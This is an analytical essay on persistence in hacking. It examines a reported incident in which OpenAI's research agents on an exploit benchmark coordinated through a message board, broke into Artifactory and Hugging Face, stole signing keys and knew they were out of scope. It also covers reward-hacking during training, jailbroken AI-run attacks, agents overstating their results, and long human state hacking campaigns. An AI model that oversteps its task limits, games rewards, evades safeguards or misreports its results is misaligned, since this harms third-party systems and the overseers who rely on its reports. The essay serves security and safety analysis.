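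How to interpret the 95% figure depends on how many agents of each model OpenAI launched. METR gives the total as tens of thousands, across several models, but neither METR nor OpenAI gives the number for each model. If OpenAI launched as many Sol agents as HPIM agents, an HPIM agent was 19 times as likely as a Sol agent to join the attack. If 80% of these agents ran HPIM, it was about five times as likely. If 95% ran HPIM, agents of both models were equally likely to join, and we can't infer anything about persistence from the 95% figure.

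Looking only at agents that had found the board reduces this problem. METR obtained records of 1,074 HPIM agents and 122 Sol agents that had found it. If the 700 attackers split 95 to 5, about 665 ran HPIM and 35 ran Sol, which would mean that roughly 62% of the HPIM agents that found the board joined the attack, compared with 29% of the Sol agents.

That difference could still come from the agents' budgets. Many agents had stopped running before the attack on Hugging Face got under way on July 11, so they couldn't join it. Of the 533 agents active on the board at that point that had been there for at least four hours, over 90% took part. If HPIM agents had larger budgets, more of them would have been around to join, even if the two models behaved identically. OpenAI gave its agents a range of budgets, some far beyond what its customers can buy, but hasn't published how these differed between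 models.

HPIM also did most of the difficult work. Its agents led the main chain of break-ins and found several ways of getting credentials. Sol agents mostly reused what was on the board. One repeated another agent's break-in, but Hugging Face's systems refused its attempts to get wider access. This may mean that HPIM was more skilled, since models that are "comparable in scale" are similar in size but can differ in ability.

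Even with equal budgets and skill, the comparison wouldn't isolate persistence, because OpenAI had also trained HPIM to work with other agents. Agents in the attack often treated requests on the board as instructions, which may have come from that training rather than from persistence.

HPIM's training had also rewarded cheating. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. In another, an agent had to change the time shown on a social media post, but the website had no way to do that. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and was rewarded. OpenAI found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing and the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication both became more common over one of the training runs that contributed to HPIM.

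HPIM may have learned about Artifactory specifically, because OpenAI trained it while the first message board was in use. Anything it learned then would have stayed in its weights after the Artifactory rebuild erased the agents' notes.

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, suspects that the key to what went wrong is that the trouble started during training. In the kind of training he describes, a model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and training makes whatever earned a reward more likely. If a task is broken, an honest attempt earns nothing however long it lasts, but an agent that keeps going until it finds a forbidden route may earn a reward. Training on broken tasks with large budgets can therefore teach persistence and cheating together, which would make it hard to say how much of HPIM's behavior came from each.

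### Did longer runs lead to worse behavior?

OpenAI's evidence on persistence is more informative than the comparison between models. Before the incident, none of its models had produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those tasks are 22% of the test, but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other task.

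METR reports that ExploitGym's creators estimate 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit with the intended flaw. That is more than 22%, perhaps because some of OpenAI's models had found correct flags by unintended routes. An agent's run ends when it solves its task, so it has no reason to look around, but an agent with an impossible task has to quit or keep going until its budget runs out. The agent that set up the main July board had decided its task was impossible before it posted a request for help. It would have done much less damage if it had given a stop response instead.

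OpenAI also found that HPIM agents were more likely to find and use the message board when they had more reasoning effort, meaning a larger allowance of tokens for thinking. This is the best evidence from the incident that persistence increased the misconduct. The agents all ran the same model, so differences in training can't explain the result, and OpenAI set the allowances, so the result doesn't just reflect which agents chose to think longer.

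It is less clear that working for longer made the agents' judgment worse. Suppose a stuck agent has a 1% chance each hour of trying something out of bounds. After 5 hours, 5% of such agents will have done so, and after 48 hours, 38%, even though no agent has become more reckless. OpenAI says that some agents pursued increasingly risky strategies as they used more effort, which would be a worse problem. To tell whether agents became more reckless or just had more time to misbehave, one would have to compare the hourly rate of misconduct early and late in the same runs.

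Either way, a short test would have found few agents misbehaving and would have badly underestimated how many would do so in a run of several days.

The agents mostly knew they were breaking the rules. Their instructions told them to use only the intended flaw, and many wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. One concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

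The agents pursued the goal that OpenAI had set them, but by means that their instructions had ruled out. That makes it hard to accept one early explanation, that the model did what it was asked. *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face weren't just* quotes two security experts, Alex Stamos and Alan Woodward, as giving this explanation.

### How the notes outlasted the agents

Agents on the board could use discoveries made by agents that had already stopped. About ten hours after the main July board appeared, an agent with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget joined. The founder sent it a compressed file of notes, including which ideas other agents had already checked. The newcomer then assigned work to other agents, and some of them passed on parts of it. METR found that 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that could be traced back to the newcomer.

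The agents also used runs that were ending to learn about the scorer. Submitting an answer ended an agent's run, so no agent could watch its own scoring. Some left behind small programs that would report to the board when the scorer started. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others whose budgets had nearly run out and pressed them to try risky experiments. After its run had ended, one of these agents sent back the beginning of the command that ran the scorer.

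Sharing notes can also make an attack much more likely to succeed. Suppose a break-in needs three discoveries in sequence, and each agent gets one try at each discovery, with a 0.5% chance of success. If 700 agents work separately, a single agent has to make all three discoveries, and the chance that any of them does is about 1 in 11,000. If they share everything, different agents can make different discoveries. The chance that at least one agent makes a given discovery is 97%, so the chance that the group makes all three is 91%.

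Real agents would gain less than this, because copies of one model tend to fail in the same ways and they interfere with each other. Agents on the board overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause. Several wasted effort on confident but wrong predictions of when their machines would restart. METR believes the group reached some milestones that a single agent couldn't have reached, however long it ran, but says it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped.

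At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some outside process killed them. All eleven agents it had identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that day. Activity on the board fell sharply, so the campaign depended on its long-running members. But the remaining agents continued the attack. They copied source code from Hugging Face almost a day later, and on July 13 they stole the key that Artifactory used to sign administrator credentials.

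On July 19, six days after the theft, agents running a different unreleased OpenAI model found that key material, and code for using it, in a part of Artifactory that anyone on the network could read. They used it to make themselves administrators again. The model came from the same family as Astra, then OpenAI's upcoming model, but had different post-training, the stage that shapes much of a model's behavior. It had no part in the original theft and didn't need to repeat the work.

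The agents also didn't need a foothold because, according to OpenAI, they could make new credentials at any time. Retiring HPIM on July 14 would not have ended the campaign. To clear the agents out, responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, disable 311 Artifactory repositories they had used for messages, and rebuild the affected machines.

### Was it "cheap persistence"?

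Recorded Future, a company that sells intelligence about hackers, interprets the incident as a case of "cheap persistence". On this reading, AI mainly lowers the cost of keeping an attack going. Human attackers have to be paid and get bored, while an agent can carry on through the night, trying thousands of small things, most of which fail.

Much of what happened fits the view that persistence mattered more than skill. The credentials that gave access to Hugging Face were public, and finding them took searching more than ingenuity. Agents that couldn't get access to one dataset asked for another or looked for a way around the refusal. But a security vendor has a commercial interest in alarming customers, and "cheap" needs some qualification. OpenAI paid for tens of thousands of agents, of which at most about 6% found the main board. METR spent about $400,000 on AI credits just to analyze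 the records of some 1,300 of them.

AISI paid $85 for a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6. At that price and length, 1,200 agents would cost about $100,000, and 20,000 would cost $1.7 million. These estimates are rough, because HPIM's actual costs and run lengths may have been very different. Still, sums like these would be small for a government and too large for most petty criminals.

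iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* emphasizes skill instead, in particular how good agents have become at combining several security flaws into one route. The agents found previously unknown flaws in both Artifactory and Hugging Face's systems. Weaker agents might have searched for just as long and found none of them, in the way that some models stall on AISI's simulated networks with most of their budget still to spend. Persistence gave the agents more chances to find a flaw, but they had to be able to recognize one.

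OpenAI puts more weight on coordination, and calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorization. The board did spread the attack. Participation jumped from about 20% of active agents to over 90% after one agent confirmed there that files could be retrieved from Hugging Face's servers. But most agents joined because they were still trying to pass their own test, rather than to follow orders from other agents. METR's analysis agents examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They classified 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, and only 25 as responding to an assignment or a division of labor.

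Others blame the missing safeguards. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* argues that reasonable monitoring would have caught the agents, and that the worrying trends in training weren't well hidden. OpenAI's later experiments lend this some support. The company built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task while taking ExploitGym. Replacing the lighter instructions it gives research models with the harness and standing instructions from its commercial coding product could cut that rate by more than 99%.

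That result is preliminary, and "could" suggests that it is close to the best case. Still, it is some evidence against the view that persistence was the main cause, because clearer instructions and a different harness seem to have prevented most of the misconduct without retraining the model to be less persistent. OpenAI hasn't reported whether the agents kept working within the rules or quit sooner, so the safeguards may have worked by making them less persistent. If the agents did keep working, a developer can have a persistent model without this kind of behavior.

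An attacker would remove those safeguards anyway, and would have a reason to use HPIM to break into a company because it keeps working on impossible tasks.

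## What do human hacking campaigns that lasted months or years show?

Governments have paid people to attack the same targets for years. These campaigns show what persistence can achieve against real, defended networks, which no benchmark does. But the effect of persistence is hard to separate from that of money and skill, because the groups that persist longest also tend to have money and skilled staff.

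The table compares eight well-known campaigns. It lists only the setbacks that became public, and there were probably more.

| Campaign | Duration | Known setbacks | Rare skill needed | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT1: Chinese theft of company secrets | At least 7 years; 356 days per victim on average | Exposure in 2013 | Little | Resumed within months of exposure |
| Volt Typhoon: Chinese access to US utilities | At least 5 years in some networks | Exposure in 2023; loss of its hijacked routers | Some | Still active in early 2026 |
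| BRICKSTORM: spying on US law and technology firms | 393 days per victim on average | Investigations by victims | Considerable | No known end |
| SolarWinds: Russian spying through a software update | At least 15 months | Two removals from one victim | Considerable | A victim investigated an unfamiliar phone |
| XZ Utils: a backdoor in a free Linux tool | 2 years and 5 months | Two technical problems | Considerable | An engineer noticed a half-second delay |
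| "Nearest neighbor": Russian spying over Wi-Fi | Weeks or months in 2022 | A blocked login; discovery by defenders | Some | Defenders removed the intruders more than once |
| Sandworm: Russian attacks on Ukraine's grid | 2015 to 2022 | One attack stopped; one that fell short | High at first, then less | No known end |
| Stuxnet: sabotage of Iran's centrifuges | About 5 years, with development | Few known | Exceptional | Security companies found it in 2010 |

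### Years of quiet access

Mandiant's *APT1* (2013) describes a group that stole data from at least 141 organizations after 2006. Mandiant believed the group was Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. Once inside a network, the group returned periodically over months or years to collect blueprints, business plans and email. It took 6.5 terabytes of compressed data from one victim in ten months.

Much of this was office work. Mandiant thought the intruders needed linguists, malware authors, people who understood the victims' industries, and a sizable IT department to maintain more than 1,000 servers. It estimated that the unit employed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands. The longest intrusion Mandiant found lasted nearly five years, but with that many staff, no individual had to stay interested in one victim for that long. As in the Hugging Face intrusion, persistence was a property of the group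 more than of any one member.

APT1 went quiet after Mandiant exposed it in February 2013, but within about three months it was attacking again from new servers, often targeting the same victims. US prosecutors charged five of its officers in 2014, and none has stood trial.

Volt Typhoon, another Chinese state group, did much less once it got in. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners concluded in *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (February 2024) that the group was preparing to disrupt power, water, transport and communications in a future crisis. It was mostly inactive, returning occasionally to steal a fresh copy of the victim's passwords. At one organization it probably took copies from three servers over four years.

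Few of these steps needed rare skill. The group often got in through known flaws that had public attack code, then used administrative tools already on the victim's machines. According to an industry report cited by CISA, the operators adjusted some commands and repeated them several times, which looks like ordinary trial and error. But the group could also find zero-days (flaws unknown to the product's maker). It studied each victim's staff and habits before breaking in, and may sometimes have avoided using stolen passwords outside working hours, when doing so might have set off alerts.

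That sort of care lowers the chance of detection on each retry. An intruder who acts only a few times a year also gives defenders little to notice. It isn't obvious whether to call this persistence or skill, because waiting months between visits takes no technical talent, but knowing what will look normal on someone else's network does.

Volt Typhoon's campaign continued despite publicity and an FBI operation that removed the group's software from hundreds of hijacked routers. The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities* reports that Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, found the group still attacking utilities through 2025. Dragos (2026) also links a newly identified group, SYLVANITE, to Volt Typhoon's operations. According to Process Online's *OT cyber adversaries increasing real-world impact* (2026), SYLVANITE breaks in and then hands over the access.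 A patient group may therefore not need to do its own break-ins.

BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, or hidden way in, that suspected Chinese spies planted on network equipment too specialized to run ordinary security software. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) reports that the spies typically kept two or more other infected devices in case they lost the main one. After one victim had begun investigating, the spies installed a new copy set to stay inactive until a date months away. If the investigators had missed it, the campaign could have resumed after the investigation ended.

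These spies were patient, but they were also more skilled than ordinary hackers. They used a zero-day at least once and kept rewriting the backdoor. Many of the intrusions began before the victims' earliest logs, so it is mostly unknown how much skill the spies needed to get in, and nobody can count the attempts that failed before the ones that worked.

### Two years of preparation

In 2020, Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in an update to Orion, a network-management program made by the US company SolarWinds. The spies had been inside SolarWinds since at least September 2019 and spent that autumn testing whether they could alter the program without anyone noticing. They inserted the backdoor only in February. Up to 18,000 customers received it. On each machine, it lay dormant for up to two weeks before contacting the spies. They then went further into only about 100 companies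 and nine US federal agencies.

The same spies were just as persistent with single victims. Volexity, a security company, removed them from a US think tank where they had gone unnoticed for years. They came back through a flaw in the think tank's email server, and after Volexity removed them again, they came back through Orion.

Another security company, FireEye, discovered the campaign in December 2020 after looking into an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, guessed that more than a thousand engineers had worked on the operation. Even if that number is wrong, a few patient amateurs could hardly have done it.

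The people behind the XZ Utils backdoor spent even longer preparing. XZ Utils is a small compression tool that comes with most Linux systems, and one unpaid volunteer maintained it. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan started sending him improvements. In 2022, other accounts, probably run by the same people, complained that he was too slow and pressed him to share control, which he eventually did. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that could have let its makers run commands on a huge number of servers.

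The new version threatened the plan by causing errors in a common testing tool, so Jia Tan released a corrected version two weeks later. Meanwhile, the developers of another Linux component were preparing a change that would have defeated the backdoor. Then Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logging in to a test machine took half a second longer than it should. In late March, he traced the delay to the backdoor, before most Linux systems had adopted the new version.

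XZ Utils is the clearest of these cases for persistence, because skill could not have replaced the time spent earning trust. Even a brilliant programmer would not have gained control of the project within a month, since the volunteer had to see a long run of useful work first. Most of what Jia Tan contributed was useful. But hiding the backdoor took skill, and its makers were not quite skilled enough. The backdoor caused a delay that a better programmer might have avoided, and that delay led to its discovery, which wasted more than two years of work.

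### Coming back after a failure

In early 2022, just before Russia invaded Ukraine (TechTarget, 2024), hackers from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, began attacking an organization in Washington, D.C., to get information about Ukraine. They guessed some employees' passwords, but the organization's online services also required a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Its office Wi-Fi required only a password. The hackers were thousands of miles away, so they broke into organizations in buildings near the target until they found a computer close enough to connect to the Wi-Fi.

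Volexity, which investigated the attack, found signs that the hackers had chained together up to three networks. TechSpot reports that they tried again several times after they were discovered. They got back in at least once, through an account whose password nobody had reset.

Finding this other route took imagination as well as persistence, since Volexity had never seen the method before. The hackers also had a zero-day, according to MITRE's *APT28 Nearest Neighbor Campaign*. Another group could have tried the login page a thousand more times without getting in.

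The GRU may have learned from an older failure too. In 2018, Dutch officials caught its officers in The Hague with Wi-Fi hacking equipment in the trunk of a car, outside the organization that polices the ban on chemical weapons. Volexity told SecurityWeek that breaking in through a neighbor's computer achieves much the same thing without the risk of being caught on site. No public evidence shows that the 2018 failure led to the new method, but an agency that keeps its people and records for years can learn in this way.

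Sandworm, another GRU group, has repeatedly attacked Ukraine's power grid. In December 2015, after months inside the networks of three Ukrainian electricity distributors, it cut power to about 225,000 customers for a few hours. A year later it attacked a transmission station near Kyiv with software written to control grid equipment directly. That outage lasted about an hour, and the part of the attack meant to disable protective equipment failed.

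In April 2022, Sandworm tried again with a new version of that software. Ukrainian officials and ESET, a Slovak security company, stopped the attack, which officials said would have cut power to about two million people. By June at the latest, the group was inside another Ukrainian energy company, and in October it caused a blackout during a wave of missile strikes. It misused functions that the control system already had, so it did not need elaborate software for the grid equipment.

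So the successful defense in April delayed Sandworm by about six months. The group kept its staff and its knowledge of how grids work, and it could try elsewhere, like the attacker in the simple model who starts again after every detection. Persistence let Sandworm keep getting in, but in seven years this well-funded group caused only three blackouts, each lasting a few hours or less. Utility staff could switch the power back on by hand.

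### "Persistence and focus"

Rob Joyce led Tailored Access Operations, the group at the US National Security Agency (NSA) that broke into foreign networks. Joyce (2016) told defenders how to make his job harder in *Disrupting Nation State Hackers*, a talk at the USENIX Enigma conference. His best-known claim, quoted in Packet Storm's *NSA Hacker Chief Explains How To Keep Him Out Of Your System*, was that with any large network, "persistence and focus will get you in" without a zero-day. He said other routes were easier, less risky and often more productive.

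One of his reasons was that networks change. A company may open its network for a weekend so that a supplier can repair a machine, and a patient attacker will be watching. If a network has such an opening in one week out of 50, an attacker who watches for one week has a 2% chance of seeing one. Over a year the chance is 65%, and over two years it is 88%. The chance rises because the attacker waits longer for the target to make a mistake, without becoming any more skilled.

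Attackers also benefit from remembering what they found earlier. NSA teams sometimes tested networks with the owners' knowledge and reported the flaws they found. According to The Register's *NSA’s top hacking boss explains how to protect your network* (2016), when the teams returned two years later, they started with the flaws on the old list, and many could still be exploited. An attacker's two-year-old notes may be out of date, but on a badly run network they can be as useful as new ones.

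Joyce also gave a reason that sounds more like skill. He said his people put in the time to know a network better than its designers did. That takes understanding as well as time. A less able team could study the same network for a year and still miss the three odd weaknesses that Joyce said his people would seize on when 97 other things passed inspection.

Joyce's claim calls for some caution, because he was urging his audience to install updates and read their logs and so had reason to stress the attacks that such habits prevent. He also said that the NSA had very few zero-days, but from that August a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked NSA tools that exploited previously unknown flaws in Cisco and Microsoft products. His claim can still be true of most large networks, since the NSA could have had zero-days without needing them there. His opinion draws on far more campaigns than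 outsiders have seen, including failures, but he gave no figures.

### Campaigns that needed a rare skill

Stuxnet is the standard example of a campaign that depended on unusual skill. The program, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. Those machines were not connected to the internet, so Stuxnet traveled on removable drives, which Joyce counted among the ordinary ways into isolated networks. The rest of the attack was far from ordinary. Stuxnet used four zero-days in Windows, found the right industrial controllers, and changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings. It probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

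Some of those steps were effectively impossible without people who understood both the controllers and the centrifuges. If a team has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding at such a step on each try, it needs about 690,000 tries for an even chance, and every failure might break something that the Iranians would notice. A patient but mediocre group might have got into Natanz and stolen documents, but it could not have carried out this attack.

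Stuxnet took persistence as well as skill. Its makers were working on it by 2005, had an early version in circulation by 2007, and changed how it damaged the centrifuges before it was discovered in 2010. A rare skill can take years of trial and error to build, mostly in private, where failure costs only money.

Operation Triangulation also depended on rare skill. In 2023, Kaspersky, a Russian security company, discovered that someone had been spying on its employees' iPhones in a campaign dating back to 2019. The attackers sent invisible messages that infected the phones without a click. They combined four zero-days, one of which used a hardware feature that Apple had never documented. The targets included malware researchers who maintained their phones well and left few of the careless openings that Joyce's teams waited for.

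These two cases are consistent with Joyce's claim, which was about getting into large networks. An attacker who will accept any way into a company with 50,000 employees has many chances, but one who has to produce a particular effect on a particular machine may have only one way to do it, and waiting won't help if they lack the skill it requires.

### What dwell times measure

Median dwell time rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 days in 2025, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). Fixed Intel gives a median of 146 days for 2015.

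The median also depends on the mix of intruders, so its tenfold drop doesn't show that intruders have become ten times less patient. Ransomware gangs, which lock up a victim's files and demand payment, have to reveal themselves to get paid. In 2025, the attackers notified the victim in 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases. When these gangs make up more of the cases, the median falls, even if spies stay as long as before.

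The recent rise may also come from a change in the mix of attackers. The share of groups seeking money fell from 55% to 41%, while the share engaged in espionage doubled to 16%. Mandiant attributes the longer stays largely to espionage and to North Koreans who get hired as remote IT workers under false identities. Both kinds of case had a median of 122 days, which is a better guide to persistent intruders than the overall median of 14 days.

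Averages such as APT1's 356 days and BRICKSTORM's 393 are not comparable with these medians, because a few very long stays can greatly raise an average. If nine intruders stay for 100 days and a tenth stays for 1,764, the median is 100 days and the average is 266. APT1's average also covers only 91 of the 141 victims. For the rest, Mandiant either couldn't see when the access ended or knew it was continuing.

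A long stay can also reflect the defender's weak detection more than the intruder's patience or skill. Suppose an intruder behaves identically in many networks. Where defenders have a 1% chance of finding it each day, it lasts more than a year 2.6% of the time. Where the daily chance is 0.2%, it lasts more than a year 48% of the time, or 19 times as often.

BRICKSTORM fits this explanation quite well. Cybersecurity Dive notes that its intruders stayed hidden for long periods despite a trend towards faster detection, and links this to their use of equipment that can't run the usual security software. Choosing that equipment took some skill, but staying for a year afterwards may have required little more than avoiding clumsy mistakes.

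### Why famous campaigns mislead

Long hacking campaigns become famous when they succeed and someone later discovers them. Suppose 200 groups each spend two years trying to get into a well-defended company, and ten succeed. Investigators write ten reports, each describing remarkable patience. Anyone who reads only those reports will think that patience works, even though 190 equally patient groups, 95% of the total, failed.

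Campaigns that defenders catch on the first day also leave little evidence. A company that blocks a suspicious email rarely learns who sent it or whether the same people had tried before. Even a serious intrusion can be hard to connect to a group. In the nearest neighbor case, SecurityWeek reports, Volexity had trouble identifying the attackers until Microsoft published matching evidence in April 2024, two years after the break-in. Volexity could not have identified them from a few failed logins. The "known setbacks" in the table are therefore mostly ones that occurred late, after the attackers had achieved enough to be worth investigating.

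The most successful campaigns may be missing too. Mandiant thought it had seen only a small fraction of APT1's activity, and Dragos's findings suggest that some of Volt Typhoon's break-ins may never be discovered. These gaps bias the record in the opposite direction, by hiding patient intruders who succeeded, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

Published dates can also make a campaign look longer than it was. The intrusion Volexity describes in its account of the Nearest Neighbor campaign took place in 2022, but MITRE dates the campaign from February 2022 to November 2024, the month Volexity published that account.

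The cases still show that long campaigns are possible. Groups have kept access for five years, and someone spent more than two years earning a volunteer's trust. But the cases can't show how often such efforts succeed, or whether a less persistent group with the same skill would have done worse. Finding out would require a complete list of a group's attempts, including the ones it abandoned. The groups presumably have such lists, but nobody has published one.

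### Which human limits would an agent remove?

Ten years after his USENIX talk, Joyce (2026) argued in *RSA Vulnerability Talk Coverage* that AI attackers' advantage is scale and patience, because machines don't get tired of reading code. Several of the human campaigns show how much fatigue, pay and office hours matter.

Yoder and colleagues found that the BRICKSTORM spies copied sensitive servers mainly between 01:00 and 10:00 UTC, which is 09:00 to 18:00 in Beijing. An agent could also work during the other fifteen hours, and it would need no linguists. Leaked messages from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, include staff complaints about low pay, which an agent would not have. A hacking group may also lose knowledge of a target when an employee leaves, but an agent's notes last as long as somebody stores them.

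Working all night isn't always an advantage, though. If Volt Typhoon did avoid unusual hours to blend in, an agent in its place would have to do the same. Much of the agent's extra endurance would then be useless against any one victim, and it would do better to divide its time among many.

A campaign also depends on political patience, since a government may lose interest in a target or decide that the campaign has become embarrassing. After the United States and China agreed in 2015 not to steal each other's trade secrets, security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions into US firms, although the decline had started earlier. Officials can still call off a campaign run by an AI agent, but because the agent makes it cheaper, they have less reason to ask each year whether it is still worth the money.

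Agents would still face other limits. APT1 set up at least 937 servers in two years to control its break-ins, and the BRICKSTORM spies used new internet addresses for every victim. Agents would also need servers and addresses, which someone would have to rent or hijack. Targets would still change passwords and replace equipment, so an agent would have to keep renewing its access, as Volt Typhoon did.

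AI agents would still risk exposure during a long campaign, but in different ways from human hackers. Mandiant traced APT1 partly through its operators' habits. In 97% of the 1,905 logins it observed, the operator's keyboard was set to Chinese, and one hacker had used the same nickname since 2004. An agent might not leave these clues, but its copies may share other habits, so a defender who learned to recognize one copy could recognize them all.

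An agent in Jia Tan's position would still have needed a couple of years to convince the volunteer, but it could have done the same on many projects at once. An agent posing as a contributor and using a million tokens a day for 29 months would cost about $750, at the price AISI paid for its runs with Claude Opus 4.6. A person paid $50,000 a year would cost about $120,000 over the same period, as much as 160 such agents.

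Running 160 campaigns increases the risk that one will be discovered. If each has just a 1% chance of discovery, there is an 80% chance that at least one will be found, which could prompt maintainers everywhere to look for the others.

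## How persistent have AI-run attacks been so far?

Volt Typhoon's hackers persisted through patience, keeping their access for years partly by doing very little with it. An AI agent can instead persist through intensity, making thousands of attempts in an afternoon. In November 2026, an agent sent about 70,000 requests to Perplexity, an AI search company, in three bursts totaling 43 minutes. Spread evenly over a year, those requests would have come to about eight an hour, and the operators of a busy website might never have noticed them.

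The deliberate AI-run attacks that have become public have mostly been intense rather than patient. Patient attacks may be rare, or they may just be hard to find.

### Four attacks compared

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the first detailed account of an AI-run attack. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic caught a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, using the programming agent Claude Code to break into companies and government agencies. The operators got around Claude's safeguards by posing as security firm employees testing defenses.

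Three more cases came to light in November and December 2026. *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an attack on a telecommunications provider and 13 organizations it hosted. The agent ran on DeepSeek Flash, a Chinese model, with a very long prompt that overrode the model's safeguards. *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (Markovic, 2026) describes an agent that attacked Perplexity to get credentials for advanced AI models sold through Amazon. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the hackers attacked French websites with a system that Google's investigators named exploit_agent.

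A dash in the table means that these accounts give no figure or description.

| | GTG-1002 | European telecom | Perplexity | exploit_agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Some sessions spanned several days | More than two weeks | About two weeks | – |
| Number of actions | Thousands of requests at peak | More than 70 sessions | About 70,000 requests in three bursts | – |
| Human direction | 10–20% of the effort | Brief messages and occasional checks | A goal set by the operator | None during the attack |
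| Response to failure | – | Changed approach; wrote a new tool | Went back to 19 of 37 dead ends | – |
| Noise | Several requests a second | Security software blocked at least two attempts | Up to 48,000 requests in 13 minutes | Noisy traces |
| Result | A handful of about 30 targets breached | Telecom breached; wider claims unverified | Nothing from Perplexity; two other companies apparently breached | Victims' data on the attackers' server |

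Three of these accounts come from companies that have something to sell. Anthropic uses its report to argue that Claude is crucial for defense, Google sells incident response, and Perplexity credits its own agent product with spotting the attack. Their request counts are probably about right, because they come from logs. But a company choosing which attack to publicize has a reason to prefer one with startling numbers over one that made eight requests an hour.

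### Who kept the attacks going?

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work in GTG-1002's campaign. People chose the targets and gave approval before Claude broke in, used stolen passwords or copied data. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. At those rates, one person could supervise 6 to 120 break-ins at once.

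The software around Claude tracked each attack across sessions, so the operators didn't have to reconstruct what Claude had done. Anthropic found signs that the group handed its access to other teams for longer operations once the agents had collected what the group wanted. People may have carried out those longer operations, though the teams may have used AI as well. MITRE dates the whole AI-run campaign to September 2025.

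The telecom attack lasted longer, but it ran in 70-odd sessions, nearly five a day, and a person was checking on them. Some of the operator's messages named targets or put machines off-limits, while others were as short as "Go on" or "Stop". "Go on" may have served the same purpose as the standard request to continue that Kang and colleagues' harness sent after every stop response. Such a message is quick to type and easy to automate, but it means the model may not have kept the attack going for two weeks entirely on its own.

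The attack on Perplexity needed less prompting because the harness assigned the tasks. The attacker used Cairn, a free security-testing framework that records what its agents learn and turns it into further tasks. In one of the attacker's campaigns, a single agent created 276 follow-up tasks in 19.5 hours, about one every four minutes, and ran up to 14 of them at once.

exploit_agent went furthest, since Google found no human involvement at any stage of the intrusion. It continuously compares widely used software before and after security updates, works out which flaw an update fixed, writes an attack and launches it. That takes endurance of a sort, because the system can watch for updates indefinitely. But it waits for an opening in software that many sites share, whereas the patient attacker whom Joyce described waits for one chosen company to make a mistake. Nothing in Otto's account suggests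 that exploit_agent kept returning to the same victim.

Leaving agents unsupervised also has drawbacks. Acronis' *BOSSAI*, published in November 2026, describes an operator in Taiwan who ran 12 agents against hundreds of organizations in 11 countries, with instructions not to bother the operator. Commercial models repeatedly refused to help with break-ins, so the operator switched to weaker models that had been modified not to refuse. The weaker models often made mistakes, and agents skipped a Honduran military base because they judged it out of scope.

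Acronis, a security vendor, calls these attacks "persistent campaigns" and confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services. The number of targets could explain much of that success. If a single attempt had a 1% chance of breaching a target, agents that tried 300 targets once each would breach three on average.

### What happened after a failure?

The telecom agent is the clearest example of resumption. Its campaign continued after security software blocked it twice. When the software blocked one of its attacks, the agent changed its approach without direction from the operator. When the software blocked a tool for moving traffic through the network, the agent wrote a replacement. Both responses took skill as well as persistence, since a less able agent might have kept launching the tool that had already failed.

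The break-in may not have required much persistence. The agent entered through a flaw that the manufacturer had fixed in August, then exploited two others known since 2013 and 2020. A competent scan might have found such flaws on the first day. The two weeks probably mattered more for how far the agent could spread once inside.

Perplexity could see how its attacker dealt with failure because the attacker had left more than 10,000 files publicly accessible on its own server. Markovic reports that Perplexity counted 37 conclusions in those files that a line of attack was a "dead end". Later tasks went back to 19 of them and used them as starting points for something new, so the harness evidently recorded dead ends without always treating them as final.

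Persistence didn't help the agent against Perplexity, whose checks on outgoing links and permissions blocked every probe. In one 14-hour period, the agent made 3,681 failed guesses at the locations of private files and opened none. More attempts don't improve an agent's chances if the target has no flaw the agent can find.

The same attacker apparently did much better at one of the two other companies, where the agent found a customer's access token in deleted code. The token still worked, and the agent used it to take control of that customer's workspace. The attacker used the same kind of persistence at both companies, so the results probably differed because of what each had left exposed.

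Perplexity cautions that the evidence for the other two breaches comes from the attacker's own records, which could overstate them (reported in Faisal, 2026, *Autonomous AI Agent Spent Two Weeks Attacking Perplexity to Steal Cloud Credentials*). Agents do exaggerate their results, as Claude did in GTG-1002's campaign, where it often claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery. The telecom agent reported reaching millions of patient records, but Malbear Labs, which investigated that attack, doesn't say whether it checked this with any victim.

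False claims of success could also make an agent less persistent, since an agent that wrongly concludes it has already succeeded may stop trying.

### How noisy were the attacks?

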